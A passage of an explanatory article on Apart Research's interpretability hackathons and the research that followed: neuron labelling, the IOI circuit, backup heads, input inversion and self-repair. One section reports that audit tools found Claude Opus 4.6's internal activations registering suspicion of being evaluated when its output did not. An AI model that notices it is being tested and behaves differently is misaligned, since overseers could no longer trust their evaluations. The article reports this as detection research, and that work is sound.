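# The research questions of Apart Research's interpretability hackathons, 2022–2023

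## The hackathons and the questions they posed

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran three weekend hackathons on the inner workings of neural networks in November 2022, January 2023 and April 2023, as part of a series called Alignment Jams. Small teams picked a question on Friday evening, worked on it for about two days and submitted a written report, which the other participants scored. Most of the questions came from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network runs from its weights and activations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, compares this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* to recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary. He gave the opening talk at all three hackathons and wrote the list of open problems that shaped the later ones.

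### The basic concepts

Most teams studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which became a standard model for interpretability research, has 12 layers.

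A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads, of which GPT-2 Small has 12 per layer, move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The MLP processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small, and each neuron computes one number from the vector at each position. That number is an activation, a term for any number or vector that the network computes for a given input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

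At the end of the stack the model gives each of roughly 50,000 possible next tokens a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often measure the logit of the correct token minus that of a plausible wrong one. For the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary", so the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Completing such sentences is called indirect object identification (IOI), and a group at Redwood Research had worked out in 2022 which attention heads in GPT-2 Small perform it. Such a subset of components, together with the connections among them, is called a circuit.

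Ablation is one of two kinds of experiment that test whether a component belongs to a circuit. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on a random other text, and checks how the model's output changes. If the logit difference collapses, the component mattered. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because a backup head, an attention head that takes over when the usual ones are missing, may have compensated.

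Activation patching needs two runs. The researcher runs the model on a text A where the answer is "Mary" and on a matching text B where the answer is "John", copies one activation from run A into run B, and lets run B continue. With $d$ for the logit difference, the usual score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_B}{d_A - d_B}$$

which is 0 if the copied activation changes nothing and 1 if it alone is enough to turn B's answer into A's.

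### Three weekends

| Jam | Dates | Entries | Suggested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11–13 November 2022 | 25 | AI Safety Ideas, Apart's own platform |
| Second | 20–23 January 2023 | 15 | Nanda's list of 200 open problems |
| Third | 14–17 April 2023 | 9 | Idea lists, papers and tools, with starter material from Nanda |

The November jam was the largest. Apart counted 147 signups and about 70 people who submitted work. They took part online or at sites in London, Paris, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta, and Apart paid out $2,200 in prizes. Apart aimed the event at mid-career professionals but let anyone in, including people who could not code, and told them that a few hours' work was enough to take part. Participants in the previous jam, on a different subject, had worked an average of 17 hours.

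At least one more interpretability jam seems to have followed in July 2023. In the tracker, the public spreadsheet of work on Nanda's problems, a contributor mentions "preliminary work" from a hackathon "this July" on how GPT-2 continues sequences such as "1 2 3 4", and links to the Alignment Jam site. Apart has continued to use the format since, and in September 2025 ARENA (2025), a training programme in AI safety, ran an interpretability hackathon in partnership with it.

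For the first jam, Alignment Jam (2022) set five criteria. ML safety, which counted double, measured how well a team argued that its result was relevant to the long-term alignment and understanding of neural networks. The other four were interpretability (a new method or a striking result), novelty, generality and reproducibility. Generality meant, for instance, that a team with a hypothesis about language models had tested it on more than one or two prompts. Participants rated each other's work, and each had to rate five assigned projects before choosing others, so that nobody could score only friends or favourites. Nanda and Esben Kran of Apart then picked the winners. Alignment Jam (2023) kept these criteria for the January jam but changed "interpretability" to "mechanistic interpretability". It had the judges choose four winners after seeing the participants' scores.

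Entries received fewer ratings each as the jams shrank. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, the front page of the November event, shows 217 ratings for 25 entries, or nearly nine each. In April, nine entries received 32 ratings in total, between two and five each. The overall score was also a plain average in April, with safety no longer counting double. Rankings based on three or four ratings can separate the top of the field from the bottom, but can hardly separate fourth place from sixth.

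After the November jam, 28 people answered a survey. On average, they put their chance of working on interpretability at 60%, up from the 52.5% they recalled from before the event, and rated their likelihood of recommending it to friends interested in AI safety at 9 out of 10. The respondents were at most two-fifths of those who submitted, and probably the more satisfied ones. The starting average is perhaps more informative than the increase, because it suggests that respondents were already inclined towards the field before the jam. There was no comparison group, and a probability stated on the last day can't show what someone did the following year, so the survey supports only the conclusion that respondents left slightly keener than they remembered being when they arrived.

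### What the first jam asked

In November the suggested questions came from AI Safety Ideas, a website that Apart had recently released in an early public version. The site gathered project ideas from forum posts and from its users. Apart saw a gap between part-time courses, which many people could take but which involved little research, and full-time programmes that required moving to London or Berkeley for three months. It planned for volunteers to choose an idea from the site, add a hypothesis and report positive or negative results, with bounties for some of them. Apart also listed what could go wrong. One worry near the top of the list was that people would work through other people's agendas and stop forming their own view of what matters, which is also a risk at a hackathon with suggested questions.

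Apart made a separate list of ideas for the jam, but only three examples survive, in the invitation. One was to reconstruct a network's input, such as text or an image, using only the activations at some layer. Success would show that the layer still holds the information needed to recover the input, but not whether the network uses that information. The second question is harder, and ablation and patching are ways to address it.

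Another idea was to evaluate the "alignment tax" of interpretable models. An alignment tax is the lost performance or added cost of choosing a safer design over the best-performing one. Here it would be how much worse a network that is easier for people to read predicts text than an ordinary network of the same size. The size of the tax matters for adoption, since few companies would accept a readable model that is much weaker.

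The remaining idea was to make models' uncertainty interpretable. A language model already produces probabilities for the next token, but it can be unsure of the wording while sure of the fact, or the reverse. Another question is whether its activations contain a separate, readable signal of how confident it is in what it asserts.

All three are reasonable research questions, but none is a weekend project as it stands. The team must choose the model, data and measure, and a beginner has no clear point at which to stop. Apart's other suggestions were even less specific: new ways to visualise features in language models, summaries of existing research, a demonstration of a more interpretable model, or a sketch of what an interpretable artificial general intelligence might look like. Participants could also study people instead of networks, for example by testing how well readers understand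 why a language model wrote what it did, or what they learn from pictures of attention patterns. Another suggestion was to study the interpretability of humans themselves, using ideas from neuroscience. The entries were correspondingly varied, covering a speech-recognition system, game-playing agents and "quantum-inspired" networks as well as GPT-2.

### Nanda's list and the quickstart guide

The January jam had a narrower subject and far more specific questions. Shortly before it, Nanda had published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of posts with problems graded from A, the easiest, to D. The list actually contains more than 200 problems, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a searchable online version of the tracker, splits it into 339 rows under nine headings.

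A typical A problem, "Sorting fixed-length lists", is to train a small transformer on sequences such as START 4 6 2 9 MID 2 4 6 9 and find out how it sorts. One B problem is to work out how a model arrives at the pronoun "she" after "Lina is a great friend, isn't". One C problem is "Sometimes GPT knows phone numbers. How?" One D problem is to find evidence for or against the hypothesis that language models improve smoothly with scale only because many tiny, sudden improvements average out. Compared with November's ideas, most of these specify an input, an expected output and often a model, so a team could start on Friday night without first designing a study.

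Nanda thought a weekend team could make progress on any problem rated A and maybe on one rated B. Only about 64 of the list's 339 rows are rated A, and 25 of those are under a single heading, the study of learned features in language models. The headings on image models and on reinforcement learning (training by reward) have no A-rated rows.

Nanda wrote the quickstart guide for this jam, as advice on "how to speedrun your way to maybe doing something useful" in a weekend. Nanda told participants to watch an hour-long video on transformers, copy a demonstration notebook to a free online computer and not spend any time setting up their own. The notebook used TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for loading a language model, reading its activations and overwriting them. Nanda advised people to choose a problem first and look up the theory when they got stuck, and thought that anyone who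 only spent the weekend learning had still had a good hackathon.

The guide recommends six areas, which differ in what a beginner needs and in how finished the result can be. Looking for learned features takes the least preparation, because it needs almost no coding and no real understanding of transformers. A feature is a property of the text that the network has learned to detect, such as "this is a number" or "this is Python code". Nanda had built a website, Neuroscope, that collected the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in various language models. Participants could browse these texts, guess what a neuron responds to, and then test the guess by typing in their own sentences.

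Algorithmic problems, like the sorting task, require more from the team, which has to train a model and use TransformerLens. However, it can ignore some complications of real language models, such as how they split words into tokens. Nanda judged this area the most likely to produce a satisfying, complete explanation. The team knows exactly what the model is supposed to compute and can check its explanation against that. The drawback is that a network that sorts four numbers may have little in common with the language models people care about.

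Toy language models, with one to four layers, are closer to full-scale ones. Participants could load twelve of them, pick an odd behaviour and try every tool on it. Nanda thought this would feel most like actual research in the field and, for the same reason, told people not to "expect to really finish anything". It also requires a good understanding of how a transformer works, ideally from having built one.

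Work on circuits "in the wild", meaning in larger models such as GPT-2, is much the same at a high level, but a team could take a shortcut by looking in another model for a circuit that others had already mapped, such as the one for IOI. Nanda expected such projects to go less deep but to get started sooner, since teams could copy the published code.

Techniques and tooling covers a mix of problems, including one of the more useful kinds of beginner project, finding cases where a standard method gives the wrong answer. "Find edge cases where ablations break" is rated A, and the list gives the backup heads in the IOI circuit as a starting point.

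The last of the six is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. One symptom is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. Teams could study superposition in networks much smaller than any language model, so starting was technically easy. But Nanda warned that it is also easy to find something striking in a tiny network that has no bearing on real ones, and that beginners usually lack the skill to tell which findings apply to real networks.

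The hackathons may also have influenced the list. Nanda had judged the November entries only weeks earlier, and several problems on the list closely resemble them. November teams had already tried two of these problems: shortening a text to the minimum that still activates a neuron, and looking for the IOI circuit in a set of GPT-2-sized models trained at Stanford.

### What became of the list

Volunteers have maintained the list through the tracker, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. Each problem has a row showing its difficulty, any completed work, and the people who are working on it or would like to. Those people must add a date so that others can see how recent their interest is. Contributors propose entries as comments, and the maintainer approves them.

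In a version of the spreadsheet with dated entries up to 15 May 2025, 18 or 19 of the first 98 problems (1.1 to 4.4) had existing work listed, depending on whether one ambiguous entry is read as finished or in progress. These included up to 11 of the 33 algorithmic problems, six of the 38 on circuits in larger models, and none of the 23 on toy language models. That pattern fits Nanda's forecast about which projects people would be able to finish. The count is only a rough guide, because some work may not have been reported, and a listed entry may be a published paper or, as with the problem on modular subtraction, a student's course project that its contributor calls "a partial solution". People were still signing up for problems in May 2025.

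By then others had moved on to different questions. In 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the project ideas it had no time for. Its reason was that Nanda's list, however useful to newcomers, was more than a year and a half old and no longer matched what some researchers considered the frontier. The new list opens with a long section on sparse dictionary learning. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

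$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and training penalises the coefficients $f_i$ so that nearly all of them are zero for any one input. If superposition is real, these directions should be better units of analysis than neurons, because each may represent a single feature. Nanda's list has a group of problems on getting rid of superposition, but none of its 339 rows is a proposal for a sparse autoencoder.

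Many of the research targets stayed the same when the tools changed. Apollo's researchers wanted someone to explain IOI again with the new methods and higher standards of proof, and to understand one very small language model completely. They didn't rate the ideas by difficulty, but they listed them with the names of the people who had suggested them, so that newcomers would know whom to ask.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review, separate from the online tracker of the same name. About 30 researchers from 18 organisations contributed, including Nanda. It is written for the researchers and funders who decide what the field should do next, whereas Nanda had written for people with a free weekend. Sharkey and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as understanding the computations inside networks in order to reach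 concrete scientific and engineering goals.

Some researchers have since taken that last point further under the name of "pragmatic" interpretability. They start from a practical problem with a model and use whatever method helps, whether or not it fully explains the mechanism. Nanda's work has also moved in this direction, away from the quickstart guide's goal of complete reverse-engineering. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists only three papers under pragmatic interpretability, compared with 44 on sparse coding. It lists nine on "model diffing", the study of what changes inside a model when developers train it further. Nanda's list already included ten problems on taking the "diff" of two models in the winter of 2022–23.

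## What neurons and activations represent

Several of the winning entries tried to work out what single neurons respond to. They usually started with Neuroscope, which showed the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron, each 1,024 tokens long. For a small model with 18,432 neurons, reading every passage would mean reading about 377 million tokens. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* also gives the difficulty of scaling manual inspection as its reason for using GPT-4.

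The passages can also mislead because they come from the top of the neuron's range, and a neuron may behave differently at ordinary levels of activation. The choice of text matters too. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an earlier Google language model, in which neurons that showed a consistent theme in one dataset responded to different concepts in another.

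### From shortest strings to graphs

Alex Foote, one of the winners in November 2022, automated part of the reading. Foote's program takes a passage that strongly activates a neuron, extracts the key sentence and removes words one by one as long as the activation stays high. It then uses BERT, a model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, to find the most likely alternatives for each remaining word. The program swaps these in and measures the activation again. This produces a set of nearly identical strings, only some of which activate the neuron.

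Foote's example was neuron 1794 in layer 3 of an 8-layer model. The shortest string was a piece of markup, apparently a link to a figure in a journal article, that began `.](bjc201156f1)`. The neuron's activation was 2.90, and it did not change when the program changed a digit or the characters after the closing bracket. Removing the opening `.]` reduced the activation to 0.04, and replacing the identifier with the word "thumb" reduced it to 0.02. Someone skimming whole passages of scientific text could easily have thought the neuron responded to medical content.

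Nanda liked the project but pointed out a mistake. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so the activation at position 5 depends on tokens 0 to 5 and not on token 6. Nanda therefore called cutting or swapping words after the peak "totally meaningless". Foote's example fits this, since the activation is exactly 2.90 whatever follows the bracket, as expected if the peak comes earlier.

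Foote developed the program further with Nanda, Kran and others. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, dropped everything after the peak token, for the reason Nanda had given. The new program starts from the peak token alone and adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half its value in the full passage. It then masks each remaining token $k$ in turn and computes that token's importance,

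$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{masked}}}{a}$$

where $a$ is the activation at the peak and $a_{\text{masked}}$ is the activation there with token $k$ hidden. A token with $I_k$ near 1 is essential, and one with $I_k$ near 0 could be anything. After trying BERT's substitutes, the program merges all the strings that still work into one graph, with unimportant tokens as wildcards.

The graph can also predict the neuron's activations. Given a new text, the program checks whether each token, together with the tokens before it, matches a path through the graph. It returns the activation stored for that path, or zero if no path matches. Anyone can then compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations, which is hard to do with a verbal guess such as "this neuron responds to legal text".

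In *Neuron to Graph* (2023), Foote, Nanda and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one modest GPU. They used ten of each neuron's Neuroscope passages to build the graph and the other ten to test it, and counted a neuron as firing when its activation passed half its maximum. They compared the graphs with two simple lookup tables. One recorded which tokens had ever activated the neuron, and the other also required the five preceding tokens to match.

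| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer | F1, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Token lookup | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Lookup with context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that happened, recall is the share of actual firings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two. The graphs do well in the first layer, where neurons tend to respond to a few specific tokens. By the last layer, they do only somewhat better than the lookup tables. Neurons there often respond to an idea that many words can express, and a method that matches exact tokens will miss most of those words.

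Even these scores are probably too high. The test passages came from the same top 20 as the others, so the test covers only strong activations. The model also used SoLU, an activation function designed to make each neuron respond to one thing, and ordinary models should be harder to interpret.

The graphs were still useful for searching. Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs overlapped by more than 90%, including a pair in layers 1 and 4 with identical graphs. Another neuron responded to almost any token in a repeated sequence. The graph of one polysemantic neuron had three separate parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase.

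*DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) put this material on a website, along with Neuroscope's passages and OpenAI's GPT-4 explanations. The site covered 25 models, though at publication it had graphs for only one. Users could search for neurons by token. Of the eight neurons that responded to "apple", five concerned the company, two concerned the fruit and one was unclear. Searches for emotion words found 20 neurons for "love", nine for "happy", three for "hate" and none for "morose". Garde and colleagues offer such counts as a rough measure of a model's emotional specificity, but the counts may mostly reflect how common the words are. The researchers also acknowledge that they had hardly tested whether the site was useful.

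### The " an" neuron

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, winners in January 2023, asked how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" when the choice depends on a word it has not yet produced. For one prompt, their entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, and the longer write-up, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, trace much of the answer to a single neuron.

It was surprisingly hard to find a prompt that made the model prefer " an" (the space is part of the token). GPT-2 Small preferred it so rarely that the researchers switched to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", preceded by a similar sentence about picking a pear. The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When "lemon" replaced "apple", it preferred " a".

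Miller and Neo then used activation patching, copying activations from the apple run into the lemon run. Layer 0, which matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, and layer 31 stood out among the MLP layers. The two researchers next patched the neurons of layer 31 one at a time, which is valid because neurons in the same layer do not feed into each other. Neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Patching the whole layer restored 49%, so the layer's thousands of other neurons contributed nothing on balance.

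One prompt is weak evidence of a neuron's general role, so Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The relationship was noisy, but the more active the neuron was, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. " an" was the top prediction only 1,500 times, although it occurred 12,000 times in the text.

The neuron's weights suggest how it has this effect. When neuron $i$ is active, it adds a multiple of its output weights $w_i$ to the vector at that position. At the end of the stack, GPT-2 computes the logit of token $t$ by taking the dot product of the final vector with the token's embedding $e_t$. Miller and Neo called the dot product of the two the congruence of neuron and token:

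$$c(i,t) = w_i \cdot e_t$$

An activation of $a$ raises the token's logit by about $a \cdot c(i,t)$, ignoring a final rescaling and assuming nothing in later layers interferes. Neuron 892 had a far higher congruence with " an" than any other neuron.

They next used congruence to look for other neurons of this kind. Picking the neuron that stood out most for a given token was not enough. The one for " though" turned out to promote " however" as well, so its activation was a poor guide to either word. They therefore required the match to be exclusive in both directions and ranked the pairs by

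$$\big[c(i,t) - \max_{t' \neq t} c(i,t')\big] \times \big[c(i,t) - \max_{i' \neq i} c(i',t)\big]$$

The first factor is the margin between the neuron's best and next-best tokens, and the second is the margin between the token's best and next-best neurons. For the five highest-scoring pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token.

This answers only part of the original question. Neuron 892 promotes " an", but something earlier in the model has to predict that a word like "apple" is coming. The patching results pointed to attention in layer 26, where information about the apple reaches the word "picked", but Miller and Neo did not investigate this further. They were also unsure how well congruence measures a neuron's real influence. Attention heads or several less congruent neurons could promote the same token, and a later layer could cancel the effect.

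Nanda was surprised that patching single neurons worked at all and found those results convincing. Nanda considered the rest of the original entry weaker evidence and "not very principled". The team had flipped the sign of the neuron's activation and called this ablation, although these neurons almost never take large negative values, so the test put the model in a state it would not normally reach. Replacing the activation with an average or a random sample would have been better. Nanda also wanted to know what activates the neuron.

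Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took up that last question in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They used congruence to pick out "next-token neurons" in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, then looked for the attention heads that drive them. They took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights, and called a head active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean. Some heads were active only for certain uses of a word. One was active for the "as" neuron after "as early" and "as high" but not after "such". The "number" neuron had one head for rankings ("number one") and another for identifiers ("passport number").

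To do this at scale, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain when each head was active and then predict its activity on ten new prompts from the explanation alone. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5, so the good examples are much better than the method's usual results. Ablating the heads gave firmer support, because the probability of the predicted word fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on the others, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The drop was small, perhaps because backup heads made up for the loss.

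### Automatic descriptions

Michelle Lo, another January winner, had also tried to automate the labelling of neurons. Lo's program used word vectors to find neurons whose top tokens were close in meaning, tried similar words to see which raised the activation, and asked GPT-3 what the words had in common. A label can fit every example in the list and still be far too broad. Nanda replied with the example of a neuron in layer 6 of an 8-layer model. It responds to the "1" in "Page: 1" in one particular document format, which is much more specific than the description Lo's program had produced.

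Cutting texts short has the opposite weakness, because some neurons respond to a property of the whole text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, a property that no single short string captures. The paper's method uses the model's weights and a sample "calibration text".

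By then much of the field had stopped treating neurons as the natural unit and moved to the directions learned by sparse autoencoders. But the sum of these directions never reproduces the activation vector exactly, one feature can split into several, and someone still has to work out what each direction means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued again for using neurons as units of analysis in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They fixed every neuron outside a chosen group at its average activation and measured how much of the logit difference between verb forms such as "are" and "is" remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, which is as compact as the best results with sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons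 had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Circuits built from that output were about 100 times larger.

This is good evidence that a few neurons can control a behaviour, at least for simple sentence templates, but weaker evidence that people can interpret those neurons. Neurons in newer models are harder to interpret because they multiply two numbers computed from the input, a gate value and an input value, and either can be negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B whose output weights promote "again". Its largest positive activations show no obvious pattern. The activations that make sense, such as those on "once" before "again", are much smaller and occur when both numbers are negative. A tool like Neuroscope, which shows only the strongest activations, would have missed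 them.

Anthropic has tried to skip the dictionary of features and produce sentences directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says of earlier tools, sparse autoencoders included, that "they don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, $V$, turns an activation vector $h$ into a short text, and the second, $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training minimises the average error

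$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. As with Foote's graphs, the score depends on how well the description predicts real activations, but here the description can cover anything that fits in a few paragraphs.

The explanations have helped researchers find a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. In another test, the model was writing a couplet that it was going to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations.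 The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

The main weakness is that the explanations contain false details. For example, the explanation for a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. The training objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across the explanations for neighbouring tokens, and confirm their conclusions by other methods. This is sensible but brings back some of the manual work.

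### Recovering the input from activations

The first jam's list suggested reconstructing a network's input from the activations at some layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with probability one, two different prompts give different vectors at the last token in a GPT-style model with randomly chosen starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps. The model as a whole therefore almost never discards information about the prompt, even though several operations in a transformer do when taken individually.

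The proof looks at the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

Every operation in the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $h$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. The paper constructs one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which shows that $h$ is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of landing in the set where $h$ is zero. Training can't move them there either, because a gradient step may stretch or bend a region of weights but does not flatten it to zero volume.

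The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round. It also excludes some hand-made cases, such as a model with identical embeddings for two tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and still found no collisions. Compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits didn't produce any either.

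Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the text one token at a time. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the program tries candidate tokens until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token fixed and repeats the process for each later position in turn. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, this takes at most $T \times V$ trials, and using gradients to guess which candidates to try first makes it much faster. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

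However, SipIt needs the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on GPT-2, also takes it as settled that the answer is unique and treats computing it efficiently as the hard part. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small change to the proof shows that the model's full set of next-token probabilities also identifies the prompt, with the same caveat about rounding.

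This result matters a good deal for privacy, because a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' text. It is less helpful for interpretability than it sounds, because a layer can hold information that the network never uses. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest prompts were only 0.001 apart. An exact search can tell them apart, but later layers may not use the difference.

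### Uncertainty

The first jam's list also suggested making a model's uncertainty readable. Natural language autoencoders are a recent example, applied to a model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the autoencoders' explanations mentioned an evaluation but the model's output did not. No one can check these explanations directly against what the model believes, so the researchers tested whether the explanations varied as expected. They mentioned evaluation more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

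This is decent evidence that the activations contain a signal missing from the output. The signal is coarse because a sentence that mentions a suspicion does not show how strong the suspicion is. The checks also concerned the model's situation, not its confidence in a factual claim.

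## Which components carry out a task

A single neuron, such as the one that promotes " an", does only part of a task. Circuit research tries to find all the components a task needs and the order in which they act. The jam teams that attempted this could follow a recent example, the circuit for indirect object identification that Redwood Research had published earlier in the month of the first jam.

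### Name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small sentences like the one about Mary and John at the shop, where "John" occurs twice and the model has to supply "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases. One can find the right answer by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and choosing the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. They label each head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero.

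At the second "John", duplicate token heads look back to the first one and record that the name has already occurred. A pair of induction heads also detects the repetition, using a different mechanism. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors for many names through each head's weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

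Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The circuit alone, with all other heads set to an average, kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But when the researchers ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the subject.

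Backup heads make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model diverge by up to 3.09, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the 26-head circuit does not include. Even so, the circuit has become a common test case for new methods, and *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) includes 40,000 sentences of this kind.

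### Backups for the backups

Lucas Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil, winners in November 2022, asked whether the backup heads were an artefact of the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, and something odd about that average might have triggered the backups. Sato's team drew the replacement from different distributions and saw similar backup behaviour each time. They also found "backup backup heads", which take over when the backups are missing too and were equally insensitive to the kind of ablation.

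Nanda wanted to know why the backup heads react as they do when another head is ablated. One possibility was that they respond to a specific direction in the ablated head's output. Nanda suggested replacing that output with its average over sentences of the same form with different names, and checking whether the backup heads' attention changes.

Four problems on the 200-problem list, which Nanda published some weeks after the submission, pursue the same subject:

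| Problem | Rating | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 2.19 | A | Do earlier heads in the circuit, such as the duplicate token heads, have backups? |
| 2.20 | B | Is there a general pattern to which heads have backups? |
| 2.24 | C | When does the model compensate for a missing name mover, and is dropout the cause? |
| 2.25 | B | Does GPT-Neo, which was trained without dropout, compensate too? |

Problem 2.19 extends the team's work to other kinds of head, and 2.24 is close to Nanda's question about the cause. The tracker links to a write-up for 2.19 and lists nothing for the other three, though published research has made a good deal of progress on them.

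### Why other components compensate

Backups can appear without dropout, although Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout explained them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. A commenter in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, an online discussion of another problem on the list, recalls Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, mentioning that GPT-Neo seemed to have some backup heads. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. It studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, trained without any form of dropout, as it recalled facts. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the model's top prediction, also pushed it down less.

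Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text, ablating one head at a time. They started from a head's direct effect $DE$, the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This self-repair appeared in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

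Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a number $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Ablating a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to a smaller $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

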